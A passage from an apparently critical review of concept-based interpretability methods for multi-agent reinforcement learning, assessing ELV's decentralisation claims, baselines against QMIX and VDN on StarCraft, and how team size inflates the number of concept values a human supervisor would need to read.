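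The context also raises a problem for decentralised use. Sun and colleagues compute it at execution from every agent's concepts, and the weights βₖ need the other agents' concepts too. Yet they describe the choice of actions as decentralised, which can be true only if the agents exchange their concepts at every step. With 16 concepts of 16 numbers each, an agent in a team of ten would have to receive 2,304 numbers per step from its teammates. A reliable network could handle this, but a robot that lost contact could no longer compute its action values as the method defines them.

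This exchange makes the comparison with QMIX uneven, because QMIX's agents act only on their own observations. In a foraging game with six agents and four food items, ELV earned about the same return whether agents could see two, four or eight cells. MA²E, an opaque method with the same mixer, did much worse than ELV at two and four cells and about as well at eight. Sun and colleagues attribute this difference to ELV's concepts. But agents that share what they see would produce the same pattern, so testing that explanation requires comparing ELV with an opaque network that exchanges as much information.

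On StarCraft maps, ELV won more often than QMIX in the hardest battles, and both won nearly every game in easy ones. On one of the hardest maps, with eight units against nine, ELV won over 90% of games. ELV received an extra reward for reaching situations it predicted poorly, which encourages exploration. Without that reward, its performance on this map dropped sharply. QMIX had no such reward, so its lower win rate doesn't show that the concept layer improves performance or even that it does no harm. Cutting the number of concepts from 16 to 8 also hurt ELV's performance on this map, which suggests that larger battles need longer explanations.

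QMIX's mixer is a neural network that people cannot read, but ELV doesn't depend on it. With VDN's simple sum in its place, ELV still had high win rates on two hard maps where ordinary VDN won almost no games. ELV's less readable parts are the context vector and the weights computed from it, which the agents use when they act. Sun and colleagues turn the pairwise weights into scores for how much one agent depends on another. In one battle, a unit's scores for its two teammates started at about 0.50 each, and the score for the teammate chasing an enemy rose to 0.541. They read this as a sign of cooperation, but such a small shift in a single battle is weak evidence.

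### The size of the teams tested

ELV has the largest teams, with two to ten agents, but people did not choose or label its concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues used human-chosen concepts with up to five trained agents. Grupen's cooking and flag games have two agents per team, and at least four agents share the river in Clean Up.

Larger teams would give a supervisor much more to read, even if performance held up. In the tag game, each defender's five concepts take up 5n + 3 values when there are n attackers. A team of five facing five attackers has 140 values in total, and a team of twenty facing twenty would have 2,060, all of which can change at every step.

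None of these studies tests a team of language-model agents. The methods would not transfer easily, because such agents can write any text instead of choosing from a handful of actions. They also often work outside simulators, which supplied the true concept values for Grupen's agents.
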